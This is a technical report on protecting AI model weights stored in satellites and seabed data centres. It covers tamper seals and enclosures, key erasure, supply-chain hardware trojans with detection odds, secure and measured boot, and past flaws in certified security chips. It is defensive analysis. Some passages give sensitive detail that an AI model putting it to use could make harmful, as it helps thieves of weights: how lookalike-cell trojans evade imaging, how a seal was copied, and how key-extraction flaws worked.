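A visitor could approach unnoticed more easily at sea than in orbit, because no public catalogue tracks submarines. In the 1970s American divers fitted recording devices to a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and returned for years to collect the tapes, until a former American intelligence employee sold the secret to Moscow. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from about five kilometres down, using a ship disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel.

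A data centre ten metres below the surface is much easier to reach. Lifting the capsule would break its power and data connections, so the operator would know at once that something was wrong, but work on the outside of the hull might attract less attention. The main protection for a site like Lingang is its position near the coast, beside a wind farm, where the authorities can watch who comes and goes. But those authorities can reach the site whenever they like, so a foreign company that put its weights there would have to trust the host state about as much as it would for a building on land.

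### Breaking a satellite is easier than robbing it

Disabling a satellite requires almost none of the steps needed to steal the weights on it. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites. China destroyed an old weather satellite with a missile in 2007, and Russia destroyed a Soviet satellite in 2021. According to the Space Force, both countries also have ground-based lasers that can blind satellite sensors, and China may have lasers that can damage a satellite's structure by the end of the decade. The Foundation finds that countries have so far used only non-destructive methods in actual wars.

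None of these attacks gives the attacker the weights. A missile destroys them along with the satellite, and a jammer leaves them where they are. Customers are the most exposed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that debris from an attack on an orbital data centre could threaten unrelated satellites for years, and that other states might read the attack as the start of a wider campaign. Past weapons tests have left 2,773 catalogued pieces of debris in orbit, by the Foundation's count. The risk of debris gives any country with many satellites a reason not to attack, though a weaker one if it expects to lose the war.

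Protection against sabotage and protection against theft call for conflicting fleet designs. NSDPI favours many small satellites over one large one because no single strike can disable them all. But if every satellite carries a complete copy of a model, a thief needs only one, while a saboteur has to disable most of the fleet. NSDPI also suggests splitting sensitive data across satellites so that no single one holds everything. Splitting weights this way would force a thief to visit several satellites, but the model would have to run over laser links, which would be slower and would probably conflict with the SL5 draft's single-facility rule.

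### Seals that somebody can read from far away

Engineers distinguish four ways of dealing with an intruder who reaches the hardware. *Tamper resistance* makes interference slow and difficult, for instance with a hard case filled with resin. *Tamper evidence* leaves a lasting sign of interference. *Tamper detection* uses a sensor to register interference as it happens, and *tamper response* is what the machine then does automatically. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from deleting secrets to permanent self-destruction.

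An ordinary tamper seal, such as a numbered sticker or a wire that has to be cut, only provides evidence of tampering. It works because someone will inspect it and the intruder knows that. Nobody ever inspects a seal on a satellite, and if the hardware is in a capsule that returns to the surface, inspectors see the seal years after any tampering.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a milder form of this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals containers and equipment at nuclear sites that its inspectors visit only occasionally. Its traditional metal seal has to go back to a laboratory, where staff compare the marks inside it with an earlier record. A newer type runs a loop of optical fibre through the sealed item and keeps sending pulses of light around it. If someone opens the loop, the electronics record the time. Inspectors can collect this record during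 a visit, or the equipment can transmit it to the agency.

Reading a seal remotely shortens the delay from months to hours or less, but the inspector then examines a signed message instead of the object itself, as she would with a metal seal. She therefore has to trust the remote seal's electronics, secret key and power supply. She also has to treat silence as a possible alarm, because an intruder may be able to stop the messages even if he can't forge them. The IAEA can send a person to the site when something looks wrong, but a satellite's owner can't, so a remote seal there has to be right without a physical inspection to check it.

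Two unusual methods might reveal tampering with a satellite. Michalevsky suggested measuring a CubeSat's mass distribution before launch and comparing it with the way the satellite spins in orbit, since an added component would change the spin. The paper calls for further analysis, and the method would surely be much less sensitive on a large satellite, where a small implant is a tiny fraction of the total mass. Companies such as HEO already photograph other people's satellites, so an operator could presumably hire one to photograph its own after a suspicious approach. The pictures might show a missing panel, but they wouldn't show anything inside.

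Response time is a tighter limit than sensor sensitivity. A satellite in low orbit may be in view of a ground station for only about ten minutes in every ninety, though laser links to other satellites can close most of that gap. An attacker with a fast link may finish copying the weights before a person on the ground can read an alarm and decide what to do, so the response has to happen on board.

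### Erasing the key in time

The usual response to tampering is *zeroization*, the deliberate erasure of secret keys. Destroying one short key makes all the stored weights unreadable, but it doesn't affect the unencrypted copy in a running machine's memory, so that memory must be cleared too. An H100, for example, moves data in and out of its memory at roughly 3.3 terabytes per second, so it could in principle overwrite all 80 gigabytes in about 25 milliseconds, as long as the chip is still responding to commands.

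*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deleting the key that a GPU needs to start. This is much harsher than deleting a satellite's key to its weights, because it makes the GPU permanently unusable, whereas the satellite's owner may be able to send a new key after an investigation.

The most mature way of triggering zeroization is a conductive mesh. The manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a foil or film covered with fine electrical tracks, often sealed in resin. Electronics inside monitor the tracks continuously, running on a battery when the device is unplugged. If something breaks a track or connects two of them, the device erases its keys. Banks and certificate authorities use such modules to protect their most important keys.

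A US government standard, FIPS 140-3, grades such modules from level 1 to level 4. At level 3, a module with removable covers must erase its keys when someone opens them. At level 4, the protection must surround the module completely and detect a hole drilled from any side, and the module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Independent laboratories test each design before it gets a certificate. In 2017, Michalevsky found that only 13 of the 332 modules on the government's list met the level 4 physical requirements of the standard's previous version. Level 4 was written for warm machine rooms, but temperatures in orbit can swing widely, so the operator would have to keep the module within its limits for years or lose the keys to a false alarm.

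A certificate isn't enough for SL5 either. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that the designers of FIPS 140-3 did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. The SL5 draft sets level 3 as a minimum, and only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. For AI chips, it calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, but according to the draft, commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise their chips will withstand.

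### Enclosures that produce the key, and enclosures full of radio

A battery-powered mesh has a weakness on a long mission because the battery has to last as long as the secret does. Another design stores no key and instead uses a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), a measurable property that varies randomly between units and that even the manufacturer can't reproduce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* both cite a version by Immler and colleagues in which the enclosure contains a fine mesh of electrodes. When the device starts up, it measures the tiny capacitances between the electrodes and calculates the key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device calculates the wrong key and the data stay encrypted.

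Immler's group later ran tests on 115 covers of this type, including physical attacks and environmental tests, and aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of the older FIPS standard. The covers were for ordinary circuit boards, which are far smaller and cooler than an AI server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such enclosures might be simpler than ones that respond to tampering, because they probably don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. That advantage is greatest while the machine is switched off, for example on the way to the launch pad. A satellite that runs inference continuously for years already has its key in use, so its enclosure would also have to keep measuring itself and trigger an erasure if it detected tampering. Many chips have a PUF that only identifies the chip and doesn't protect anything around it, so buyers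 should also check which kind a product contains.

Radio waves can monitor a whole case for tampering without wrapping it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues put small antennas inside the metal case of a server. The way the waves bounce around depends on the position of everything inside, so a foreign object or a shifted part changes the signal. Under ideal conditions the system could detect a needle a tenth of a millimetre thick. It was less sensitive in a running server, where fans turn and parts warm up, but it still worked over a ten-day trial.

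Of the three approaches, this is the only one whose published tests involved a complete, working server, but it was an ordinary server, and ten days is short compared with a five-year mission. Tampering might be easier to detect on a satellite. One cooled by liquid or heat pipes needs no fans, and nobody opens it for maintenance, so any movement inside is suspicious. But its parts will expand and contract as its temperature changes, and some will fail, which could cause false alarms. A system that only detects tampering also needs something to act on the alarm, which again means erasing keys and facing the consequences if the alarm is wrong.

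### Heat, pipes and cables

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these enclosures on an AI server at full load. The certified modules are typically plug-in cards that use tens of watts. A single H100 can draw 700 watts, and SpaceX's AI1 design supplies an average of 120 kilowatts, thousands of times what such a card uses. All of that power turns into heat that has to leave through the protective boundary, and the fast connections between chips have to cross it too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identifies both as unsolved, since every pipe and cable through the boundary needs an opening.

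*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers boundaries around one chip, one circuit board, a tray of accelerators (AI chips), a full rack or something larger. A small boundary encloses less heat and is easier to build, but traffic between the chips then travels outside it and must be encrypted. A boundary around the rack keeps that traffic inside, but it also encloses all of the heat and thousands of parts that might fail or move. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds a cheap partial measure, in which components check one another's identities and won't work in a new combination, so an intruder couldn't simply swap a part.

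Tamper-evident enclosures may be easier to build for unreachable facilities than for data centres on land. A server in a normal rack needs large air vents, and technicians need to open it. Satellites and seabed capsules already need a closed shell with few openings, and their makers give up repairs anyway. On a satellite, a few coolant pipes running to the radiators are easier to secure than a wall of grilles. But this advantage remains theoretical until someone builds such an enclosure and reports how it performs.

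### The secure weight module

The most ambitious proposal is a new, purpose-built device called a *secure weight module*, which would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would take requests and return answers, but its hardware would have no operation that releases the weights. The proposal builds on RAND's 2024 idea of a hardware security module for AI. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, then held a workshop. They report that participants ranked the module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. Confidential computing, which works with existing chips, ranked fourth.

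The module's appeal is that it would be simpler than a conventional confidential computing system, which depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if it had a flaw. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would keep the weights and the users' data in separate areas of memory, joined only by fixed pathways, and a separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. Gekker and colleagues think such a chip might be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

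Most of the tamper-resistant module is still to be invented. Existing key-storage modules contain fairly simple electronics, while this one would contain what amounts to a complete GPU and produce as much heat. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it should lose less than about 10% in performance. Someone also has to write a specification for tamper resistance against states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing the technology itself would take 18 months to four years. Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, the technology would be ready in January 2028 at the earliest, after SpaceX hopes to have launched its first Starmind satellite. The complete module is probably several years from production.

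Even if the enclosure were perfect, a customer who sent enough questions could train an imitation of the model on its answers. Decades of research established which operations a key-storage module can safely offer to strangers, but Gekker and colleagues point out that no comparable body of work exists for AI inference. They suggest limiting the detail in each answer, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Putting the data centre in orbit doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the model still has to answer questions from people on the ground.

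The proposed design would store the weights in write-once memory, so nobody could load a different model after the first. This would matter more in orbit than on land, because a company could replace a module on the ground when it had a better model, but a satellite would be stuck with the old one. Allowing updates would avoid that, but the module's designers would then have to secure the path for loading new weights for as long as the satellite flew.

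## Supply-chain checks before the facility is sealed

An attacker who can't reach a satellite in orbit may still be able to reach its parts on the ground, where many companies handle them over months or years. If nobody notices the tampering, it remains for the working life of the satellite. The owner of a facility on land can remove a suspect batch of boards the same day a warning arrives, and can retest old boards when better tests become available. A satellite's owner has only the tests that existed before launch, and if a warning comes later, can only switch off the suspect part or abandon the satellite.

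The hardest alterations to find are *hardware trojans*, malicious changes to a chip's circuits. A trojan might leak secrets or disable a security check, and it may do nothing until a particular event triggers it. Somebody who has recorded the encrypted weights on their way up needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt them, so a trojan could leak the model without sending terabytes to Earth. It could hide the key in a tiny amount of ordinary traffic, which a limit on outgoing bandwidth would not stop.

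### Who handles the hardware

Most companies that design advanced chips, including Nvidia, don't manufacture them. They send layout files to a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips for other companies. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes who could alter the design at this point: someone who intercepts the files, a hacker who breaks into the foundry's file storage, or a single employee with access. None of them needs help from the rest of the foundry, because it will manufacture whatever the files contain. Several more companies then handle the chip before it reaches orbit or the seabed.

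| Stage | Who has access | How far one change can spread | What an inspector can compare the hardware with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company's engineers, and suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks | Every chip of that model | Very little, since the design itself contains the change |
| Chip manufacture | Foundry staff, and anyone who handles the layout files or masks | A batch, or part of one | The designer's files |
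| Packaging and board assembly | Packaging firms, memory makers, contract manufacturers, parts dealers | A batch, or a single board | Drawings and a trusted board |
| Integration | Server makers, builders of the satellite or capsule, test laboratories | One facility, or a few | Assembly records and photographs |
| Transport, then launch or submersion | Freight companies, warehouses, customs officers, launch or ship crews | One facility | Seals, and records made before the journey |

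Tampering early in the supply chain affects many chips, so some customer is more likely to discover it. But if a rogue engineer alters the design itself, comparing the chips with the design won't reveal the change, because every chip will match. Tampering late in the chain may affect only one board, and the attacker can pick the board that is going to fly. A foundry worker usually can't tell which GPUs will end up in orbit. Making special versions for space would remove some of that protection, because anyone who sees a board made only for satellites knows where it is going.

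SpaceX builds and launches its own satellites, so fewer outsiders handle them just before launch than would handle a startup's satellite launched by another company. SpaceX has no such advantage with the chips, which it buys from Nvidia.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Most of their supply-chain requirements are broad because they rely on existing NIST guidance. A company has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and assess them continuously. It should buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers to keep out counterfeits. Its contracts must include security duties that its main suppliers pass on to their subcontractors, and checks must extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. Chip makers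 must use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacture and integration.

A private buyer can enforce only some of these checks. It can refuse a delivery, but it can't easily inspect a foundry on another continent. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when working for the government. Buyers also have to negotiate the security features of AI chips while the chips are still being designed, which favours the very largest customers.

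The draft calls for diverse suppliers where feasible, and for other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. Diversity helps protect weights when an attacker must defeat every supplier's part, as with two encryptors from different makers placed one after the other on the same link. But if half of a fleet uses one company's chips and half uses another's, and every satellite holds the whole model, a thief can succeed by compromising either company. Splitting the fleet this way helps against sabotage but makes theft easier, as does adding satellites.

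The draft's acceptance test covers a sample of AI chips, but the draft doesn't specify how large the sample should be. The test checks that the host computer can't read the chip's isolated memory, that the chip produces valid attestation reports, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These checks are sensible, but a chip with a dormant trojan could pass all three. The draft addresses sabotage in a separate requirement to inspect critical hardware before first use, and the value of that inspection depends on what the instruments can detect.

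### Looking inside the hardware

An X-ray of a circuit board can reveal an extra wire or component if the inspector has a drawing or a trusted board to compare it with. One such component is an interposer, a small device that sits between a processor and its memory and reads the traffic. Nobody appears to have published how often this check works on AI server boards. The circuits inside a chip are much harder to see. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods sharp enough to show them need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and the other methods that leave the chip intact have limited resolution.

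The practical way to see a chip's circuits is to destroy the chip. The inspector removes the silicon from the back and photographs what is underneath with an electron microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that they couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team changed the design files instead. A second team then looked for differences between the chips and the files, without knowing where the changes were.

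The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where they caught only three of the six cells that the first team had replaced. They also had 517 false alarms, 360 of them on that same chip. Dust caused many of the false alarms.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with better software, which found all of the changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. The original misses were therefore partly a software problem, which is now solved. But the first team had placed its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. On three of the four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that their method could not tell apart. The 28-nanometre chip had the most, with five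 pairs.

To show what this could mean, the researchers altered the design of a small processor. At 28 nanometres, swapping two cells was enough to let any program act with the highest privileges. They never manufactured the altered processor, but the swap would not have been visible in their images of the cells involved. More sensitive microscopy might reveal it, but they consider the cost impractical for a whole chip. The better remedy is for chip designers to avoid the lookalike cells, which would make the chip only slightly larger or slower. A satellite owner would have to persuade the chip maker to do this years before launch.

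Modern AI chips are also much larger. The 28-nanometre images covered slightly less than one square millimetre and took about 36 hours to record. At that speed, imaging the roughly 814 square millimetres of an H100 with one microscope would take about three and a half years. Faster microscopes exist, but the H100 has finer features than any of the four chips in the study, so it would need sharper images. A chip imaged this way also can't be flown afterwards, so it can only provide evidence about other chips from the same batch.

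### Electrical tests

Electrical tests leave the chip intact, so an inspector could run them on the same chips that will be launched. Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, measured the power a chip draws during an encryption, separated the measurement into its frequencies and trained a model to recognise the traces of a trojan. They focused on trojans that leak secrets, and argued that finding one after it has been triggered is too late.

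The method identified dormant trojans with an average accuracy of 89.6%. Accuracy was highest for trojans with a constantly running counter (up to 100%) and lowest for one that only changes the chip's leakage current (77.3%). The researchers tested the method under favourable conditions, using recordings from a reprogrammable laboratory chip with a known encryption circuit and training a separate model for each of eight known trojans. When they simulated normal variation between chips, average accuracy fell to about 80% in the most severe case. Someone checking a GPU for an unknown trojan would have no examples of it to train on.

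*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most tests for hardware Trojans based on a chip's electromagnetic signals need a trusted reference or labelled examples. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) point out in *COVERT* that a buyer of off-the-shelf chips has neither the design nor a chip known to be clean, which rules out most published methods.

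Hasan and colleagues tried to get around this by using an open processor design similar to the one they wanted to check. They looked for events that rarely happen inside the open design, because a trojan's author would want a trigger that ordinary tests never set off. They then had a language model write programs to cause those events. On two other processors, the programs set off more than 80% of the rarest events. This may activate a trojan, but somebody still has to notice what it does. The approach would be hard to use on Nvidia's GPUs because Nvidia doesn't publish a comparable open design for them.

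### How many boards to inspect

A buyer who can't inspect every chip has to rely on a sample, which is risky. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a dishonest foundry may put a trojan into only part of a batch, so taking a few chips apart doesn't show that the rest are free of trojans.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker has altered 5 boards in a delivery of 1,000. The buyer picks 100 at random and inspects them perfectly. She misses the attack only if all five altered boards are among the 900 she leaves alone. The chance of that is

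(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59

so her chance of finding at least one is about 41%. To reach 95% she has to inspect about 450 boards. If the inspection destroys them, she has lost nearly half of the delivery and still has a 5% chance of having missed the attack. If the attacker altered a single board, she would need to inspect 950. The calculation also assumes that she chooses the boards herself, because a dishonest supplier who chose them would obviously send clean ones.

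Inspectors sometimes miss alterations on the boards they examine, which lowers the odds further. If an inspector recognises only half of the altered boards she examines, inspecting 100 gives her about a 23% chance of catching at least one, and she needs to inspect about 900 to reach 95%. If she recognises fewer than about 45%, she can't reach 95% even by inspecting all 1,000. These figures are optimistic because they treat each miss as independent, whereas an instrument that misses an alteration on one board is likely to miss the same alteration on the other four. If the inspection method can't detect the alteration, inspecting more boards doesn't help.

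A satellite with 72 GPUs contains few enough boards that its owner could X-ray and electrically test every one rather than a sample. Senevirathne and Rezaei report an average error rate of 10.4% for dormant trojans. A test that wrongly flagged 10.4% of unaltered boards and missed 10.4% of altered ones would, if applied once to each of the 1,000 boards, flag about 108, of which four or five would really be altered. That many false alarms might be intolerable for a data centre on land, but an owner who can never touch the hardware again after launch could reject all 108 boards. Even then, there would be a 42% chance that at least one altered board had passed. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but not if a particular trojan was hard to detect.

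### A spacecraft borrowed overnight

Even a perfect inspection is valid only until the hardware leaves the inspector's control. In the best-documented example, the CIA borrowed a Soviet spacecraft for a night in late 1959 or in 1960. The declassified documents don't make the date clearer than that, according to Popular Science's *The CIA’s Bold Kidnapping of a Soviet Spacecraft*.

The Soviet Union toured several countries with an exhibition that included the upper stage of a Luna moon probe. American analysts suspected that the stage was real. Officers confirmed this when they got access to it for about 24 hours after one of the shows, although the Soviets had removed the engine and most of the electronics. The CIA then wanted a second look at the markings that would show who had made the parts. Finer, one of the team, told the story in an internal account, *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*.

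Soviet guards watched the exhibits day and night, so the officers waited until the stage was on its way to a railway yard. A Soviet checker there recorded each crate as it arrived, but he couldn't contact his colleagues at the exhibition. The CIA arranged for the Luna crate to leave last and diverted the truck to a rented salvage yard, while the checker gave up waiting and went to supper. Four men worked on the stage from about 7:30 p.m. until 4 a.m. They removed some 130 bolts from its base and cut a wire that carried a stamped plastic seal, which their colleagues copied that night. The checker found the truck waiting at 7 a.m. and showed no surprise. Finer knew of no sign that the Soviets ever found out.

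The photographs let analysts identify the stage's probable manufacturer and establish that it was the fifth one built. According to the CIA's *The Real Star Wars* (2026), the examination was important in working out the spacecraft's weight, power and payload limits.

This stage was an exhibit that was never going to fly, and the officers were there to collect information, not to sabotage it. But they took two electrical couplings without anyone noticing, so they could presumably have added a part too. An inspection at the factory would not have caught that. A checker who knew when the truck had left might have caught it, and today a tracking device probably would. Before the facility is sealed, someone can still check the seals on a shipment, but the CIA copied a seal, so the checker also needs a way to recognise a forgery. The safest time for a final inspection is immediately before the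 facility is sealed, when the hardware no longer has to travel.

### Trusting the satellite's owner

Space Fabric, the satellite security design by Rezabek and colleagues, starts after all of these checks and relies on the owner of the computing hardware to supply genuine equipment and keep it physically intact until launch. It explicitly excludes trojans introduced before launch from its threat model. The design reduces the trust that customers must place in any single supplier, partly by avoiding secret keys installed at the factory, but this does not reveal an altered circuit.

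Limiting the problem in this way is reasonable, since no communication protocol could prove that a chip hasn't been tampered with. The limit matters most when different companies own the satellite and the weights. An AI developer that rents space on someone else's satellite is relying on the company that has the most time alone with the hardware. The developer could send its own inspectors to the factory and the launch site if the satellite's owner agreed, but otherwise it would have to take the owner's word that the hardware was safe.

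## Hardware roots of trust and on-board keys

After launch, a developer has to rely on reports from the satellite's own computer to decide whether to release the key to its weights. Those reports are only as reliable as the root of trust, the component from which every other check starts. The root of trust must start only approved software and keep a secret key that nobody has copied.

### A verified start

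*Secure boot* begins when the power comes on and the processor runs the *boot ROM*, a short program built permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM loads the next program, the bootloader, and checks its digital signature using the owner's public key, which comes with the bootloader. To prevent anyone from substituting another key, the boot ROM hashes this key and compares the result with a hash stored on the chip in *fuses*, memory in which every change is permanent. If the key and the signature are both right, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the program that will handle the weights.

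The hash in the fuses isn't secret, so a thief gains nothing by reading it. Losing the matching private key, which stays on the ground, is much more dangerous because the boot ROM will run any program signed with it. An owner who wants to know exactly what is running therefore also needs a record of measurements. Altered software signed with the stolen key would pass the signature checks, but its measurement wouldn't match the one the owner expects.

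The machine keeps this record in a *measurement register*, often inside a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). No program can write a value of its choice there. It can only add a measurement, and the register then changes by a fixed rule:

new register = hash(old register joined with new measurement)

Real registers commonly hold 256 bits. For illustration, suppose the register and the measurements are numbers below 100, and the "hash" joins the two numbers, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Three programs load in sequence twice, first normally and then with an altered operating system.

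| Program loaded | Measurement, normal start | Register | Measurement, altered system | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | | 0 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Operating system | 17 | 4117 → 43 | 52 | 4152 → 78 |
| Model-serving program | 68 | 4368 → 3 | 68 | 7868 → 11 |

The final value changes from 3 to 11, although the last program is the same in both cases. The bootloader measured the altered operating system before running it, so the operating system can't remove that measurement. To hide the change, it would have to add a false measurement that returns the register to 3. This is easy with the toy hash, where reporting 60 instead of 68 works. With a real 256-bit hash, nobody knows a better method than guessing, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

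The TPM can also hold a key and release it only while the register contains a particular value. In the example, it would release the key for the weights if the register held 3 and withhold it if the register held 11. Engineers call such a key *sealed*. A satellite with a sealed key can restart by itself when no ground station is in view. If the owner instead sends the key from the ground after every restart, she can refuse to send it, but the satellite can't use its model until it makes contact.

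Neither arrangement helps once the machine is running. If someone breaks into the model-serving program through a bug an hour after startup, the register still holds 3 and the key is already in use. Legitimate updates are awkward too, because a new operating system produces a new final value. The operator has to seal the key to that value before the restart, or the satellite will restart without access to its weights.

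### Who installed the secret

The satellite's computer needs its own private key to sign a report. A thief with a copy of that key could imitate the computer on a machine in his own building, ask the developer for the key to the weights, and perhaps get it. So it matters where the private key came from and who else has held it. Rezabek and colleagues compare four existing designs with their own, Space Fabric.

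| Design | Where the root secret comes from | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (SGX and TDX) | Intel puts a key into each chip during manufacture | That Intel erased its copy |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | AMD fuses a different secret into each chip during production | That AMD keeps these secrets safe |
| Arm (CCA) | The chip's manufacturer installs a key | The manufacturer's handling of keys and certificates |
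| OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust | The manufacturer derives a key from physical variations in the chip and writes it to permanent memory | That the manufacturer did this correctly and erased its copy |
| Space Fabric | Two secure elements create keys after launch | That the elements enforce their own rules, and that the operator registered them correctly |

This comparison covers what a thief could gain, not cases in which one succeeded. It also uses the criterion on which Space Fabric does best. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that Intel's designs have a tighter boundary, because the processor measures the software, derives the keys and signs the report inside a single package, whereas Space Fabric spreads these jobs over three chips.

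Secrets installed at the factory will be hard to avoid in AI hardware. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a root of trust inside each AI chip, with a hardware-provided identity and its own key storage, so a pair of secure elements elsewhere on the board wouldn't satisfy it. Space Fabric could control the release of the key to the weights, but the GPUs using the weights would presumably still identify themselves with secrets their maker had installed.

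### Keys created in orbit

Each Space Fabric satellite carries two secure elements. The SE050, from the Dutch company NXP, has an unpublished design and a high-level certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate security products. The circuits and firmware of the other, Tropic Square's TROPIC01, are public, so outsiders can audit how the chip creates keys.

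When the computer first starts in orbit, a measured program checks that the key slots in both elements are empty. Each element then generates two key pairs, one to identify the satellite and one to sign reports, and its rules prevent the private keys from leaving. The check guards against an attacker switching on the board before launch so that it generates its keys early. The attacker couldn't extract those keys, but they would have existed on Earth, where he had access to the hardware.

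Before launch, the operator registers only public information, such as serial numbers, certificates and a hash of each element's locked settings. At first contact with the ground, the verifier receives the new public keys and ties them to the registered elements. From then on, both elements must sign every report, so forging a report by breaking the elements requires breaking both makers' products. The signatures take well under a second.

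The operator still has to register the right chips. If an insider entered the identifiers of a board in his own laboratory, the verifier would accept that board's keys unless a separate location check caught it. A serial number alone also can't prove that a new key came from a particular chip, because anyone can copy it. Space Fabric relies on a signed statement from the SE050 about how it created its keys, and on a certificate tied to physical variations in the TROPIC01. Both presumably depend on something unique already in the chip when it left the factory, so the owner still has to trust the manufacturers to some extent.

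The connection between the main processor and the two elements is unencrypted. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because nobody can easily attach a probe to it in orbit, but they say it would be unacceptable on the ground and that the hardware needs full protection until launch. A device hidden on the connection before launch could presumably replace a report on its way to the elements. Both elements would then sign the false version, so using different makers would not help. A flaw in the main processor would have a similar effect, because the processor prepares everything the elements sign.

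If the verifier's policy allows it, a satellite that loses one element to radiation can continue with a single signature, which avoids losing a working satellite to one dead chip. But an attacker who had already broken one maker's element would only need to make the other one fail. A developer that accepts single signatures for the release of weights gives up most of the benefit of having two elements.

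Rezabek and colleagues built the system from a USB Armory Mk II, a computer the size of a flash drive, and a Raspberry Pi that passes messages to it. This hardware is enough to demonstrate the protocol, but it is very different from a rack of GPUs. The prototype also has only one secure computer, which they call a single point of failure, and they plan to add a second.

### Flaws found after certification

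Secure elements go through the strictest security evaluations in the industry, yet serious flaws have remained in some of them for years. Processors have also had flaws in the checks they run at startup. The four cases below show what an operator may have to repair mid-mission, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out products in which nobody has found a flaw.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Could a remote update fix it? |
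|---|---|---|
| ROCA, in Infineon security chips (2017) | The public key, and at most about $40,000 of computing for a common key length | Yes, if the chip accepts new firmware. Otherwise the owner can sometimes change the type of key |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon security chips (2024) | A few minutes next to the chip, with expensive equipment | Only if the product accepts new firmware |
| EntrySign, in AMD processors (2025) | Administrator rights on the machine | Yes, with new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer |
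| i.MX boot ROM, in NXP processors (2017) | Physical access, or a way to deliver a malicious file | No, only a new chip |

**ROCA** is the most worrying precedent for keys created in orbit, because the flaw was in key creation itself. Chips with an Infineon software library generated RSA keys (a widely used type) with a hidden structure. Anyone could use this structure to calculate the private key from the public one, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, a laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Certified products had contained the flaw since at least 2012, and the researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. Distance would not have protected a satellite, because it has to send its public key to Earth.

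Large vendors released software updates. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* offered optional replacements for one of the company's products and noted that keys generated outside the device were unaffected. A satellite operator could send up such a key, but it would have existed on Earth, which Space Fabric is meant to avoid. Elliptic-curve keys, the type that Space Fabric uses, were a better option because the same Infineon chips generated them correctly. The old key still couldn't authenticate the new one, since an attacker might already have calculated the old key, so the operator would need some other proof that the new key came from the satellite.

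The EUCLEAK attack exploited a step in Infineon's signature calculation whose duration depended on a secret. A probe beside the chip could pick up these timing differences. NinjaLab, the French security laboratory that found the flaw, says it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. Fourteen years is much longer than a satellite in low orbit is likely to work. Distance helps here because the attacker needs to be near the chip, so the dangerous period is before launch. A key created in orbit doesn't exist then, so this case supports Space Fabric's approach.

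Infineon had a corrected library that, as far as NinjaLab knew, hadn't yet passed certification. The flaw also affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on them for security reasons, and heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the company would consider replacements case by case. Blocking updates makes sense for a device that costs little to replace and stays in its owner's pocket, but on a satellite it would leave the flaw in place.

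STMicroelectronics, by contrast, released certified firmware updates after academics found that they could recover keys from some of its TPMs by timing thousands of signatures, according to the company's *Information on ECDSA signature generation*. Such timing attacks may not need a probe, since an intruder who controls the satellite's main computer could perhaps measure the delays from there.

NXP's products have had problems as well. *EUCLEAK*, a set of slides by Roche, the researcher behind the discovery, describes how NinjaLab recovered a key from an older NXP chip in 2021 and used it to clone a Google security key. This is a reason to want a second maker's signature, though it isn't evidence of a flaw in the SE050.

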